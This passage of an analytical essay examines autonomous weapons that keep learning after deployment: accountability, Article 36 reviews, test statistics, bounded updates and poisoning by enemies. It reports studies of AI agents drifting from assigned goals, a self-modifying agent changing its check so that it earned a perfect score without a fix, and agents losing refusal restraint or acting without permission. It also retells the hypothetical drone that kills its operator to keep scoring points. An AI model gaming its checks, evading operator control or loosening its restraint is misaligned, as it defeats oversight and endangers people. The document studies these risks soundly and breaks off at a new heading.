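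*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the rules of accountability need rethinking, because otherwise they will make the accountability gap inevitable and put responsibility on the wrong people. It also objects to Heller's contrast between humans and weapons, because armed forces mostly plan to use the two together. An officer who approves a target suggested by software may be the last person involved in the decision and the one least able to check it.

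### A tolerable rate of error

Simpson and Müller's main proposal is to treat the weapon like a bridge. Engineers must build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, inspectors must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses under conditions it should have survived, at least one of them is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the tolerance level.

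For weapons, public authorities would set that level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only under the approved conditions. If a weapon kills one civilian for every hundred combatants, and that rate is morally permissible, then those deaths are tragic but no one is to blame for them.

The proposal needs a limit on how much risk people may impose on civilians who never agreed to it. Let $r_1$ be a civilian's risk of an unjust death when the enemy's force is entirely human, and $r_2$ the risk when it includes the weapons. Simpson and Müller require that

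$$r_2 < r_1$$

and that $r_2$ be as low as technology can make it. They borrow some figures to explain why a lower total number of deaths would not be enough. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it raises the risk for one million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000, and ten of the 11 deaths fall on them. That seems unfair even though fewer people die. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 deaths and nobody worse off. They think the weapons could resemble the third policy, since one side's soldiers would escape danger and the other side's civilians would be safer than before.

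This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that a weapon is impermissible if it causes deaths for which no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that such deaths would occur, leaving a "blameworthiness gap", but say that ordinary machines such as lifts already create one. They also compare the weapons with soldiers fighting the same war, while conceding that the weapons might make governments more willing to start a war.

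If a weapon learns in the field, $r_2$ may rise or fall with every update. In another of their examples, regulators might allow an anti-malarial drug if no more than 1 in 1,000 patients hallucinated. A regulator can approve a drug on the strength of a trial because the tablets on sale are the same as those in the trial. If the tablets kept changing after they were sold, the trial would be weak evidence about the ones patients took. For a field-learning weapon, the authorities would therefore have to limit the updates as well as the initial error rate. The proposal could still work, but regulators would have to do much more than issue a single licence.

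### Signing for it in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that a person of high military or political standing could volunteer to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. The person would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility even without any causal link to the machines' actions beyond the agreement, and would enjoy the prestige of the office in exchange. Champagne and Tonkens argue only that someone can agree to answer for these weapons if a state uses them, and do not endorse the weapons themselves.

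They admit that assigning blame this way resembles scapegoating, but say that informed consent makes it fair. Consent does remove much of the unfairness to the official, but it doesn't give him the knowledge or control that Matthias says responsibility requires. It is also hard to see how his consent could be fully informed when the machine will keep changing after he signs. Oimann objects that such arrangements may settle who is liable without satisfying the victims' wish to see the right person punished. If a minister who had never heard of the munition went to prison for the van crew's deaths, their families might reasonably feel that the state had punished a substitute.

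The arrangement could still do some good beforehand, because a minister who expected to answer personally for every strike would have a strong reason to ask what the munitions had recently learned.

### The ambulance

An invented case helps show how much of the responsibility gap comes from learning. A munition dives on a vehicle when the vehicle's score for "radar truck" reaches 0.90. During testing, an ambulance with a tall radio aerial scores 0.60, so the munition does not attack it.

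The field-learning version then flies forty sorties. The munitions pass their updated weights back by data link, and each sortie starts where the last one finished. The update still counts a silenced signal as a success. Enemy radar crews switch off whenever they hear an explosion nearby, so even strikes on doubtful vehicles look like successes, while a munition that holds back silences nothing. The ambulance's score rises by an average of 0.008 per sortie:

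$$0.60 + 40 \times 0.008 = 0.92$$

On the next sortie, a munition dives on the ambulance and kills the crew and their patient. The threshold for attack is still 0.90, but the munition now reaches it on weaker evidence.

A frozen munition would hit the same ambulance only if it had scored the ambulance above 0.90 from the start. Suppose it did, because its training pictures included no ambulances with aerials.

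| Person | Frozen munition | Field-learning munition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Knew which pictures were in the training set; could have added ambulances | Knew that silence was an imperfect sign of success; could have limited how far scores might move |
| Tester | Could have found the error by trying such an ambulance | Tried one, and the munition correctly held back |
| Approving official | Knew the measured error rate of the version that flew | Knew the error rate of a version that had since changed |
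| Commander | Knew that ambulances used the road; could have asked for a test and relied on the result | Knew the same, but the original test result would have misled him |
| Soldier who launched it | Could not see the error | Could not see the error, and had forty apparent successes as reassurance |

Testing could have revealed the frozen munition's error before the first launch. If the testers never tried an ambulance, they were negligent, because anyone could have predicted that ambulances would be on the road. The official who accepted their report was perhaps negligent too. If they tried thousands of ambulances and missed only this unusual one, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame, so even a weapon that never changes can leave a gap in responsibility.

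The testers of the field-learning munition did their job. The engineers understood the update but did not know how the enemy's radar crews behaved. The commander had reports that the crews switched off their radars after every explosion, but did not know that the munition would register each shutdown as a success. Neither the engineers nor the commander knew enough to predict the drift. It would be unfair to punish either for the whole outcome, so the case so far supports Matthias.

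But someone could have put the two pieces of knowledge together. Even without them, running the original test pictures through the updated model every five sorties would have shown the ambulance's score climbing from 0.60 to 0.64, then 0.68 and 0.72. An officer who saw those figures and kept flying would have had reason to know of the danger, and would be responsible for what followed. If no one was assigned to check, the people who fielded the weapon are responsible for that omission, because such drift is a known possibility. Most of this gap comes from how they organised the work, which they could have done differently.

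Regular checks would not catch everything. The munition might learn to attack a vehicle missing from the test pictures, or go wrong between checks. Testers can also miss a vehicle when they test the frozen munition, but its service record helps make up for the omission. If it has passed over the same ambulance forty times in similar conditions without diving, the commander has good reason to expect it not to dive the next time. Forty harmless passes by a field-learning munition are much weaker evidence, because learning has changed it somewhat since then.

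## Can a weapon that keeps changing be tested and reviewed?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This legal review depends on evidence from tests. If the weapon changes after the review, the reviewers may have approved a different version from the one in use.

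### What reviewers check

A weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances should never enter service, but reviewers can approve, with conditions, one that would be unlawful only in some. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the conditions where it was accurate.

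Article 36 reviews must cover weapons, methods of warfare, such as attacking with swarms of drones, and "means" of warfare, which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He counts Lavender, the software Israel used to mark suspected members of armed groups in Gaza, as a means of warfare even though people made the final decisions. A state must check all of these against every rule of international law that binds it, including human rights law, and a state that buys a weapon can't rely on the seller's review. But reviewers need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and Article 36 doesn't require them to judge whether the weapon is ethical, so a weapon could pass review and still be wrong to use.

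More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count that found fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. Others may also conduct them, since states usually keep their reviews secret. The United States has not joined but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. As far as outsiders can tell, though, most countries do not review new weapons at all, whether or not the weapons keep changing.

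There is also no agreed pass mark. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time could pass. Some weapons reviewers told them that it depends on the case. Some experts would compare the weapon with a human soldier, while others think a machine should be allowed fewer errors.

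### When a review is due

A state reviews a weapon while studying, developing, buying or adopting it, usually more thoroughly as the project advances. Buchan argues that a material change makes an old weapon "new" again. Software that defends a state's own network needs another review if it is modified to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He therefore rejects the view of some states and scholars that weapons with AI need continuous review while in service.

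His examples are all changes that somebody decided to make. Such a change has a date and a description, and the person who ordered it can call the lawyers. The slow drift that led the field-learning munition to an ambulance over forty sorties gives nobody that occasion, because no single sortie looks like a material change. (The Pentagon's rule about "substantial" changes has the same weakness.)

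The ICRC sets a stricter test, under which a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Almost every update to the munition's weights does that at least slightly, so the test, read literally, would require a new legal review after every sortie.

### Reviewing what the weapon has not yet learned

Tim McFarland, a lawyer, and Zena Assaad, an engineer, think weapons that learn in the field raise unique concerns for reviewers. In their 2023 paper, they start with the simplest solution, which is to do all the review work in advance.

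Reviewers would have to study the learning procedure itself and work out every legally important behaviour it might produce. They would need to anticipate everything the weapon might encounter, including the actions of a clever enemy, how each encounter would alter its software, and what the altered weapon would then do. McFarland and Assaad conclude that this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

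Two other difficulties make review harder, although they also affect weapons that have stopped learning. First, when a weapon picks targets, its reviewers have to consider the rules on attacks, such as distinction and proportionality, which lawyers have normally left to the commander. Second, reviewers may be unable to find out why the software does what it does. Buchan adds that without such an explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

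Many lawyers have therefore proposed reviewing the weapon repeatedly after it enters service. Officials would approve it for a limited set of situations, monitor it in use, and re-evaluate it as it changed. McFarland and Assaad see the appeal of this approach. States that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new, and it makes little difference whether an engineer or the weapon itself modified it.

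Article 36 exists to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. If reviewers look at a learned behaviour only after the weapon has adopted it, the weapon may already have killed people by acting on it. For example, a review that finds a weapon has learned to attack ambulances is useful, but it comes too late for any crews the weapon has already attacked.

McFarland and Assaad's answer is to make every review look forward. Each must cover what the weapon does now and also whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. If $R_k$ stands for all the behaviours the weapon could adopt between review $k$ and review $k+1$, and $L$ for the lawful ones, the condition is

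$$R_k \subseteq L \quad \text{for every } k$$

That is, everything the weapon could become in the interval must already be lawful. They ask reviewers for sufficient confidence about this, not certainty.

The condition fixes the timing problem, but reviewers still have to make the same kind of forecast that was infeasible at the start. They can make it easier only by shortening the interval or restricting what the weapon may learn. McFarland and Assaad accept that designers will probably have to constrain the learning. If reviewers can't predict even one day's learning, the permitted interval falls to zero and the munition has to wait for approval of each update, which makes it a frozen weapon that people retrain between missions.

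Reviewers would also need to reach weapons in a combat zone, bring scarce expertise with them and, unless the munitions shared their weights, examine each one separately. Researchers are working on weapons that report their own changes and flag the need for a review, but these reports can mislead if the measurements behind them are flawed, as with the field-learning munition, which would have reported forty successes.

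### A munition that learns to hit more often

Not every change to a weapon should trigger a new legal review. McFarland and Assaad distinguish optimising a behaviour from modifying it. Their example of optimising is a weapon built to "locate and shoot" that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target. Its purpose hasn't changed, and it has only become better at achieving it.

Suppose, though, that a munition learns that it hits radar trucks more often when they are parked in crowded streets, where they can't drive away. To use invented figures, it destroyed 70 trucks and injured three bystanders per 100 launches before learning this, and it destroys 85 and injures seven afterwards. If optimising means finding better ways to reach a fixed goal, the munition has only optimised, because its goal hasn't changed and it now reaches that goal more efficiently.

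McFarland and Assaad anticipate this by counting an improvement as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of illegal behaviour. They suggest forbidding a weapon to learn to fire closer to civilians than its original review assumed, even if firing closer would make it more likely to destroy the target. Under that definition, the munition has modified its behaviour and needs a new review.

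This is the right result, but it depends entirely on the added restriction. The important question is now whether the change put anyone at greater risk, not whether it altered the weapon's means or its ends, and somebody has to measure that risk. Designers could write a minimum distance from civilians into ordinary code, outside the part that learns, so that the rule stayed fixed while the weapon's aim improved. The rule would still fail whenever the sensors missed a person standing behind a wall, as it would on a weapon that does not learn.

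### Three thousand clean trials

Statistics show how much evidence an update can destroy. Suppose testers present a munition with 3,000 scenes containing civilian vehicles, and it never attacks one. They can't conclude that it never will. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

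$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the munition fails less than once in 1,000 such scenes. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 clean trials. If the munition failed once during testing, they would need about 4,740 trials in total to support the 1 in 1,000 figure.

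The calculation assumes that the test scenes resemble those the munition will meet, and that the munition in the field is the version that was tested. The first assumption can fail even for a frozen munition if the war moves somewhere new. Both can fail for a munition that learns in the field. After its first update, the 3,000 clean trials all belong to the version it replaced. The testers have no trials of the new version, so $n$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

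A tiny change in the weights will usually leave most behaviour alone, so the old trials still have some value, but the few behaviours that do change can make the system unsafe. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained a software agent to cross a simulated frozen lake, a grid of sixteen squares with holes in the ice. At first it always crossed safely. They then moved the holes, trained the agent on the new layout, and tested it on the old one again.

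The share of completely safe crossings had fallen from 100 per cent to 10. The software lost the old skill even though it received a signal telling it which layout it was on. It still chose a safe move in 88 per cent of the squares where a wrong move could drop it through the ice. An inspector who sampled those squares would have rated it fairly well, but a mistake in just one square on its usual route was enough for the agent to fall in.

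This toy problem shows why a tester can't check a few familiar cases after an update and assume the old result still holds. It doesn't provide a failure rate for any weapon.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the whole test after each update. That takes 120,000 trials if the munitions share one set of weights and update them after each of forty sorties, or six million if fifty munitions each learn separately. A computer can run stored pictures through a model quickly, so these numbers are less of an obstacle than they seem for testing target recognition alone. Live trials with vehicles, smoke and jamming are much harder to repeat on that scale.

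Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version that fails exactly once in 1,000 scenes has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 fresh trials cleanly. If forty versions in a row were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

Officials who approved every version with a clean record would therefore probably approve an unsafe one at some point. They could set a stricter standard for each version, but that would require even more trials.

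### What a proven limit on change would restore

Old test results regain their value if engineers can prove how far the new version may differ from the tested one. Let $d$ be the largest share of scenes in which the two versions would make different decisions. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{tested}} + d$$

Suppose the tests support a failure rate below 0.001 and engineers prove that $d$ is no more than 0.0005. They can then conclude, without repeating the 3,000 trials, that the new version's failure rate is below 0.0015, or three in 2,000 scenes.

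The limit has to apply to the total change since the test. If each update could alter 0.0005 of decisions, forty updates could together alter 0.02 of them, and the guaranteed maximum failure rate would rise to about one in 48.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe a method that measures change from the tested version. They start with a model that meets some requirement and compute a region around its weights within which every possible setting also meets it. In the simplest version, each weight $w_i$ gets its own permitted range:

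$$w_i^{\text{tested}} - a_i \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; w_i^{\text{tested}} + a_i$$

Training proceeds as usual, but whenever a step would move a weight outside its allowed range, the software sets that weight to the nearest limit. This method rules out any change that would break the requirement, unlike the penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used against forgetting.

In the frozen lake experiment, 60 per cent of crossings on the old layout were completely safe after retraining with a penalty like Kirkpatrick's. When Anisimov and colleagues instead kept the weights inside a proven region, all crossings on the old layout were completely safe, and the agent learned the new layout just as well. On bigger lakes, it did modestly worse on the new layout.

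A proven region would let officials review a whole range of future versions at once, which is close to what McFarland and Assaad want. US Food and Drug Administration guidelines, cited by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, are a civilian parallel. They let makers of medical devices plan updates in advance if the makers can show beforehand that the updates will be safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that without such a guarantee, even a benign update to a safety-critical model calls for complete re-evaluation.

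The method is far from ready for battlefield use. Anisimov and colleagues needed a finite list of every situation in which the agent could make a dangerous move, with the safe moves marked. Such a list is easy to make for a grid of sixteen squares, but nobody can list every arrangement of vehicles, people and weather on a road. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work from samples instead, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and testers must again rely on counting trials. The calculated bounds also become looser in deeper networks, so the method may allow almost no change to the early layers.

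Even a perfect proof covers only the written requirement. The agent that stayed safe on the old lake was not guaranteed to be safe on the new one. A munition could likewise continue to spare every ambulance in the test set and still learn to attack a vehicle that nobody had thought to include.

Some makers of military software instead put a monitor around the part that makes decisions. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, describes monitors that keep a system within tested bounds while it runs and can switch it to a fallback mode or return control to a person. A monitor might enforce a boundary on the map or a limit on the number of strikes, regardless of what the munition has learned. It is less useful when the munition misidentifies a target, because to detect that an ambulance has been mistaken for a radar truck, the monitor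 would have to recognise the ambulance itself.

### When the enemy supplies the lessons

Test statistics describe errors that happen by chance, but an enemy causes errors on purpose. Armies have long used disguise and decoys. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. That would work against a weapon that has stopped learning, and a crude version would work against a soldier with binoculars.

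An enemy may also be able to shape what a weapon learns by shaping what it observes. A decoy wastes one munition, but a false lesson can persist after the deception ends and, if the munitions share their weights, spread to the whole fleet. The weapon might learn to ignore real targets. It might also learn to attack protected ones, which could help an enemy discredit the force that launched it. Roff was right to warn that someone could hijack a learning weapon through its sensor data, although she did not say how much influence an enemy would have.

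An enemy can also teach false lessons to weapons that are frozen between retrainings, because their makers use footage from the front and the enemy appears in it. But people can catch a false lesson before the update is released. For a weapon that updates itself in flight, the best defence is to limit what any lesson can do. The guarantee that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe holds for any new data, including data an opponent has chosen, but an enemy could still push the weights anywhere inside the permitted region.

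A legal review covers a weapon's normal or expected use. In war, that includes use under enemy interference, though somebody might argue that interference is misuse and so outside the review. The ICRC observes that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Tests in which nobody tries to mislead the weapon therefore poorly represent the conditions in which it will learn.

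### Learning to hold fire

Learning can make a weapon less safe, but a weapon might also learn to kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known humanitarian case for armed robots. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to be shot at before it shoots. It doesn't act from fear or revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. He thinks robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect.

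Most of that case doesn't depend on learning in the field, since a weapon that doesn't change after deployment can also hold fire until it is shot at. Still, Arkin's designs included a part that changes during a mission. Besides a "governor" that blocks strikes forbidden by its written rules, he proposed an "adaptor" that can only make the robot more restrained. When a strike does more damage than expected, the adaptor raises a number representing guilt. As that number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, one class at a time.

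William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, draws a similar distinction for legal reviews. He would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians and other protected people more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits its makers set to reflect the law. For weapons that fall between those two cases, he wants testing to establish exactly how the designers have limited the learning and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

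Boothby's asymmetry is morally attractive, but an ordinary learning model doesn't preserve it. Because every score comes from the same weights, training that makes the munition less likely to attack one vehicle may make it more likely to attack another.

Engineers could enforce the asymmetry by giving the munition two models. One is frozen and has passed its tests. The other keeps learning. If $s_0(x)$ is the frozen model's score for an object $x$, and $s_t(x)$ is the learning model's score at time $t$, the munition attacks only when

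$$s_0(x) \ge 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad s_t(x) \ge 0.90$$

The learning model can block an attack but can never allow one that the frozen model would reject. So however badly it learns, the munition will not attack an object that the tested version would have spared in the same situation. The 3,000 clean trials therefore remain useful evidence for decisions about a single object.

Tests of the frozen model are less informative about a whole mission than about a single decision. Suppose the frozen model wrongly gives a certain van a score of 0.95. In most missions that error never matters, because the munition finds a real radar truck first and blows itself up. If the learning model starts vetoing attacks on real trucks, the munition flies on and may reach the van. Unless the learning model vetoes that attack too, its added caution about trucks leads to the van driver's death. A reviewer would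 need to test whole missions as well as individual decisions, and might add a time limit after which the munition disarms itself.

The arrangement also gives up much of what a commander would want from learning. The munition could never learn to attack radars that use a new signal if the frozen model didn't recognise them. An enemy might also teach it to veto every attack, which would make it useless to the commander but pose little problem under Article 36.

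### Soldiers learn and software gets patched

One argument that learning weapons raise no new problem is that armies already cope with change. Engineers patch the software in missiles and aircraft, and nobody says this makes them impossible to test. Boulanin and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to receive frequent updates, and think states will therefore probably have to review them more often than weapons without complex software. They add that nobody has settled which updates should require a new review.

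The comparison is partly right, because patches also undermine old test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright on software that fails during a test and is then fixed. They show that keeping both the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assuming the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than discarding the earlier results and counting again from zero. If a munition attacked a van on its hundredth trial, testers would need 3,000 clean trials if they started again, but another 4,640 or so after the failure if they kept it on the record.

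The same caution makes sense for a munition that has "learned from" a mistake. Its owners shouldn't assume the problem is fixed until they have evidence that it is.

But a patch normally exists before anyone installs it, so people have a chance to test it, even when the change takes place in the air. In April 2026, as the Lieber Institute describes, a test aircraft called Talon IQ flew for three hours while control passed among programs from three companies. Lawyers could have reviewed all three programs on the ground. When a weapon learns in flight, the new version starts operating as soon as it exists. Remote patches still present a problem, because the Lieber Institute warns that they come so quickly that it is harder to keep auditable records up to date.

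Soldiers also change with experience, but their learning doesn't need prior approval because the law applies to them directly. Armies teach recruits the law instead of running 3,000 trials on them or asking a lawyer to certify what they might learn later. Experience may make a soldier a better shot or more brutal, but he always has a duty not to fire on an ambulance, and a court can question him if he does.

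A weapon has no duties, so its reviewers and commander have to make the legal judgements for it in advance. The ICRC insists that the user of an autonomous weapon must be able to judge, before activating it, whether every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. That is already hard on a busy road with a weapon that doesn't change. It is harder with one that is still learning, because the user has to judge strikes by a version of the weapon that doesn't exist yet.

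## Could a learning weapon change its goals or refuse orders?

Roff's most dramatic fear in her OxPol essay is that a weapon free to change its sub-goals may one day also change its goals, and then obey unjust orders or refuse just ones.

A munition's "goal" is whatever its software works to bring about, such as an end to radar signals. The word doesn't imply that the munition wants anything. People say a machine has changed its goal when any of four things has happened, but usually the goal hasn't changed.

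| What happens | Munition example | Does it need change after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a new means to the same goal | It approaches from behind a ridge, where the radar crew sees it late | No; a route planner with fixed rules can find the ridge on a map |
| It meets the letter of the goal and misses the intent | It explodes in an empty field, the crew switches off the radar, and it records a success | No; it could learn this in a simulator before anyone fields it |
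| It has learned a different goal from the intended one | Every radar truck in training towed a generator, so it hunts generators and hits a field hospital's | No; a frozen weapon can have this fault from its first day |
| It rewrites the goal itself | It replaces the line of code that defines success as "signal stopped" with "munition dived" | Yes |

The engineers chose a bad measure of success in the empty-field case. In the generator case, their measure may have been perfect, but the model learned something that happened to correlate with it, so the munition would pass every test in which trucks tow generators. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for software that improves itself, warns that "competent behavior does not imply correct goal pursuit".

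Only the self-rewriting munition can change its goal, and only if its designers left it able to edit the line of code that sets that goal. The field-learning munition keeps its goal even when its weights change in ways that lead it to pick out the wrong things, as happened with the television vans. A munition can also do harm by finding a new way to pursue the same goal, as when one learned to strike in crowded streets.

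### Can a sub-goal take over?

There is a decent theoretical argument against Roff's step from sub-goals to goals. Suppose a system judges every plan, including any plan to alter itself, by its present goal $u$. It would switch to another goal $u'$ only if it expected the switch to serve $u$ better:

$$E[u \mid \text{pursue } u'] > E[u \mid \text{pursue } u]$$

A weapon that judged changes to itself by its current goal would rarely have reason to change that goal. A munition whose goal is to destroy radars, for example, would destroy fewer of them if it started hunting vans. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Everitt and colleagues established results in 2016 about goals surviving self-modification, but only for idealised agents and under certain conditions. Real software doesn't usually evaluate its own changes this way. A munition that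 learns in the field follows its update formula, whatever the effect on its goal.

Experiments with language models give Roff some support. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to pursue profit as a step toward that goal, then switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the models did afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its original goal after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The models failed to sell their old polluting shares more often than they bought new ones.

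Nobody retrained these models during the test. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior, which they could see in the growing record they read before each decision. A sub-goal can therefore displace a goal even in a system that is not being retrained, if the system reads a record of its past actions.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found them much more resistant. Almost none drifted over 30 rounds of messages urging the fund to change course. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, several continued in the same direction. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly,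 but kept the old shares. A similar problem could arise if a new aircraft took over a mission and received the log of an aircraft that had drifted.

### What self-modifying software has done

The best-known program that rewrites itself is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It began with one coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. In each round the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent analysed the logs of its own test attempts, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The archive kept every new version that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because weak versions sometimes led to strong ones. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software repairs, up from 20 per cent. On a second set of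 tasks, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The machine never changed its goal and had no way to. People had chosen the tests, the machine could not alter the procedure for picking parents, and the language model inside it was frozen. It did find new ways to pursue that goal, such as using finer editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best.

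In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to fix a fault that made it report using tools it had never used. One version earned a perfect score without fixing the fault, by changing its code so that the check no longer detected it. As in the empty-field explosion, the agent met the literal terms of its goal without solving the problem.

Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which extends its own tools while working on a task. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) mentions Hyperagents, a design that is closer to the machine Roff imagined because it can also edit the procedure it uses to make its next change.

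More worrying results come from agents that learned from ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways in which agents change: retraining themselves, storing memories, making tools and rearranging how they work. One coding agent spent three rounds repairing software and saved what it learned. It had refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, but refused only 54.4 per cent with the saved lessons in memory, although its weights had not changed. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it still refused only 66.9 per cent.

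The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent that behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the sixtieth round it had learned that refunds earn high ratings, and its record collapsed. Models that retrained themselves, by contrast, got worse gradually.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in seven models, tested partly in a simulated household. The agents built up experience from harmless chores only. Afterwards, all seven carried out more of the harmful instructions they received; for DeepSeek-V3.2 the share rose from 24.5 to 36.4 per cent. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates mostly fell back to about where they had started, so the increase came from the content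 of the memories. The memories were all examples of completing tasks, and they made the agents more likely to act.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to large numbers of personal-assistant agents that could edit their own instructions, memory or tools, and to twins that could not. This is the comparison that matters most here, and none of the studies discussed so far makes it. Each group made 3,435 attempts at tasks where they might leak private details, invent facts or act without permission. The agents that could change themselves failed 1,105 times (32 per cent), and their twins failed 833 times (24 per cent). In 591 cases, both failed.

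Das and colleagues also report a much larger gap, 43.9 per cent against zero, but it comes from cases they had searched for, in which the changing agent might fail where its twin was safe. The search probably also widened the gap between 32 and 24 per cent, since those attempts include the candidates tried during the search. Self-modification made these agents less safe, but most of the failures would have happened without it. It also made them more useful. In the cases found by the search, they completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the twins.

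Some evidence points the other way. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' instructions and survived repeated rewriting, even in a GPT-4o run with 101 versions. But Stroganov measured what the instructions contained, not how the models behaved, and the coding agent in Shao's study shows that conduct can change a great deal while the model stays the same. GPT-4o also overstated how much it had changed in one revision, calling it a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives.

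No system in these experiments adopted a new purpose of its own. The agents kept doing what users asked, often better than before, but they lost some of their earlier restraint. In a weapon, that loss could be a more serious problem than a new purpose, because a commander whose munition still hunts radars well has no obvious reason to suspect that anything has gone wrong.

### What carries over to a weapon

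A small image recogniser on a munition has no file of memories and never learned to refuse requests, so the percentages above don't apply to it. They are more relevant to mission-planning software built on language models, and to aircraft whose advice depends on a record of the flight so far.

Two findings should hold more widely: software that changes itself to raise a score will exploit whatever the score leaves out, and a lesson that was useful in one setting can do harm in another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, points to the same tension between adapting and staying within constraints in robots that continue to learn.

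A weapon would learn at a different pace, though. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks of computing and used tests that were easy to repeat. A munition makes only one dive, so a fleet that learned only from real strikes would have few examples, and an elaborate change of goal in mid-campaign would be unlikely. The fleet could collect far more examples in simulation, but people could then examine what it had learned before it flew.

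### The drone that never attacked its operator

People often cite a story from 2023 as proof that a military AI has already rebelled. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a summit in London about a drone that was learning in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. It earned points for each missile it destroyed, but sometimes the operator told it not to strike. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said, according to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*.

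No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the summit, added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

The thought experiment is reasonable, but the imaginary drone never changes its goal, which is to score points. Its designers forgot to include obedience to the operator in the scoring. Deducting points for forbidden strikes wouldn't be enough, because the drone could avoid the penalty by killing the operator before he forbade any. Awarding points only for strikes he had approved would remove the motive to kill him, since the drone could earn no more points once he was dead. The drone also learns this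 behavior in training, so it would act the same way if its learning were frozen the day before its first real mission.

### Obeying unjust orders

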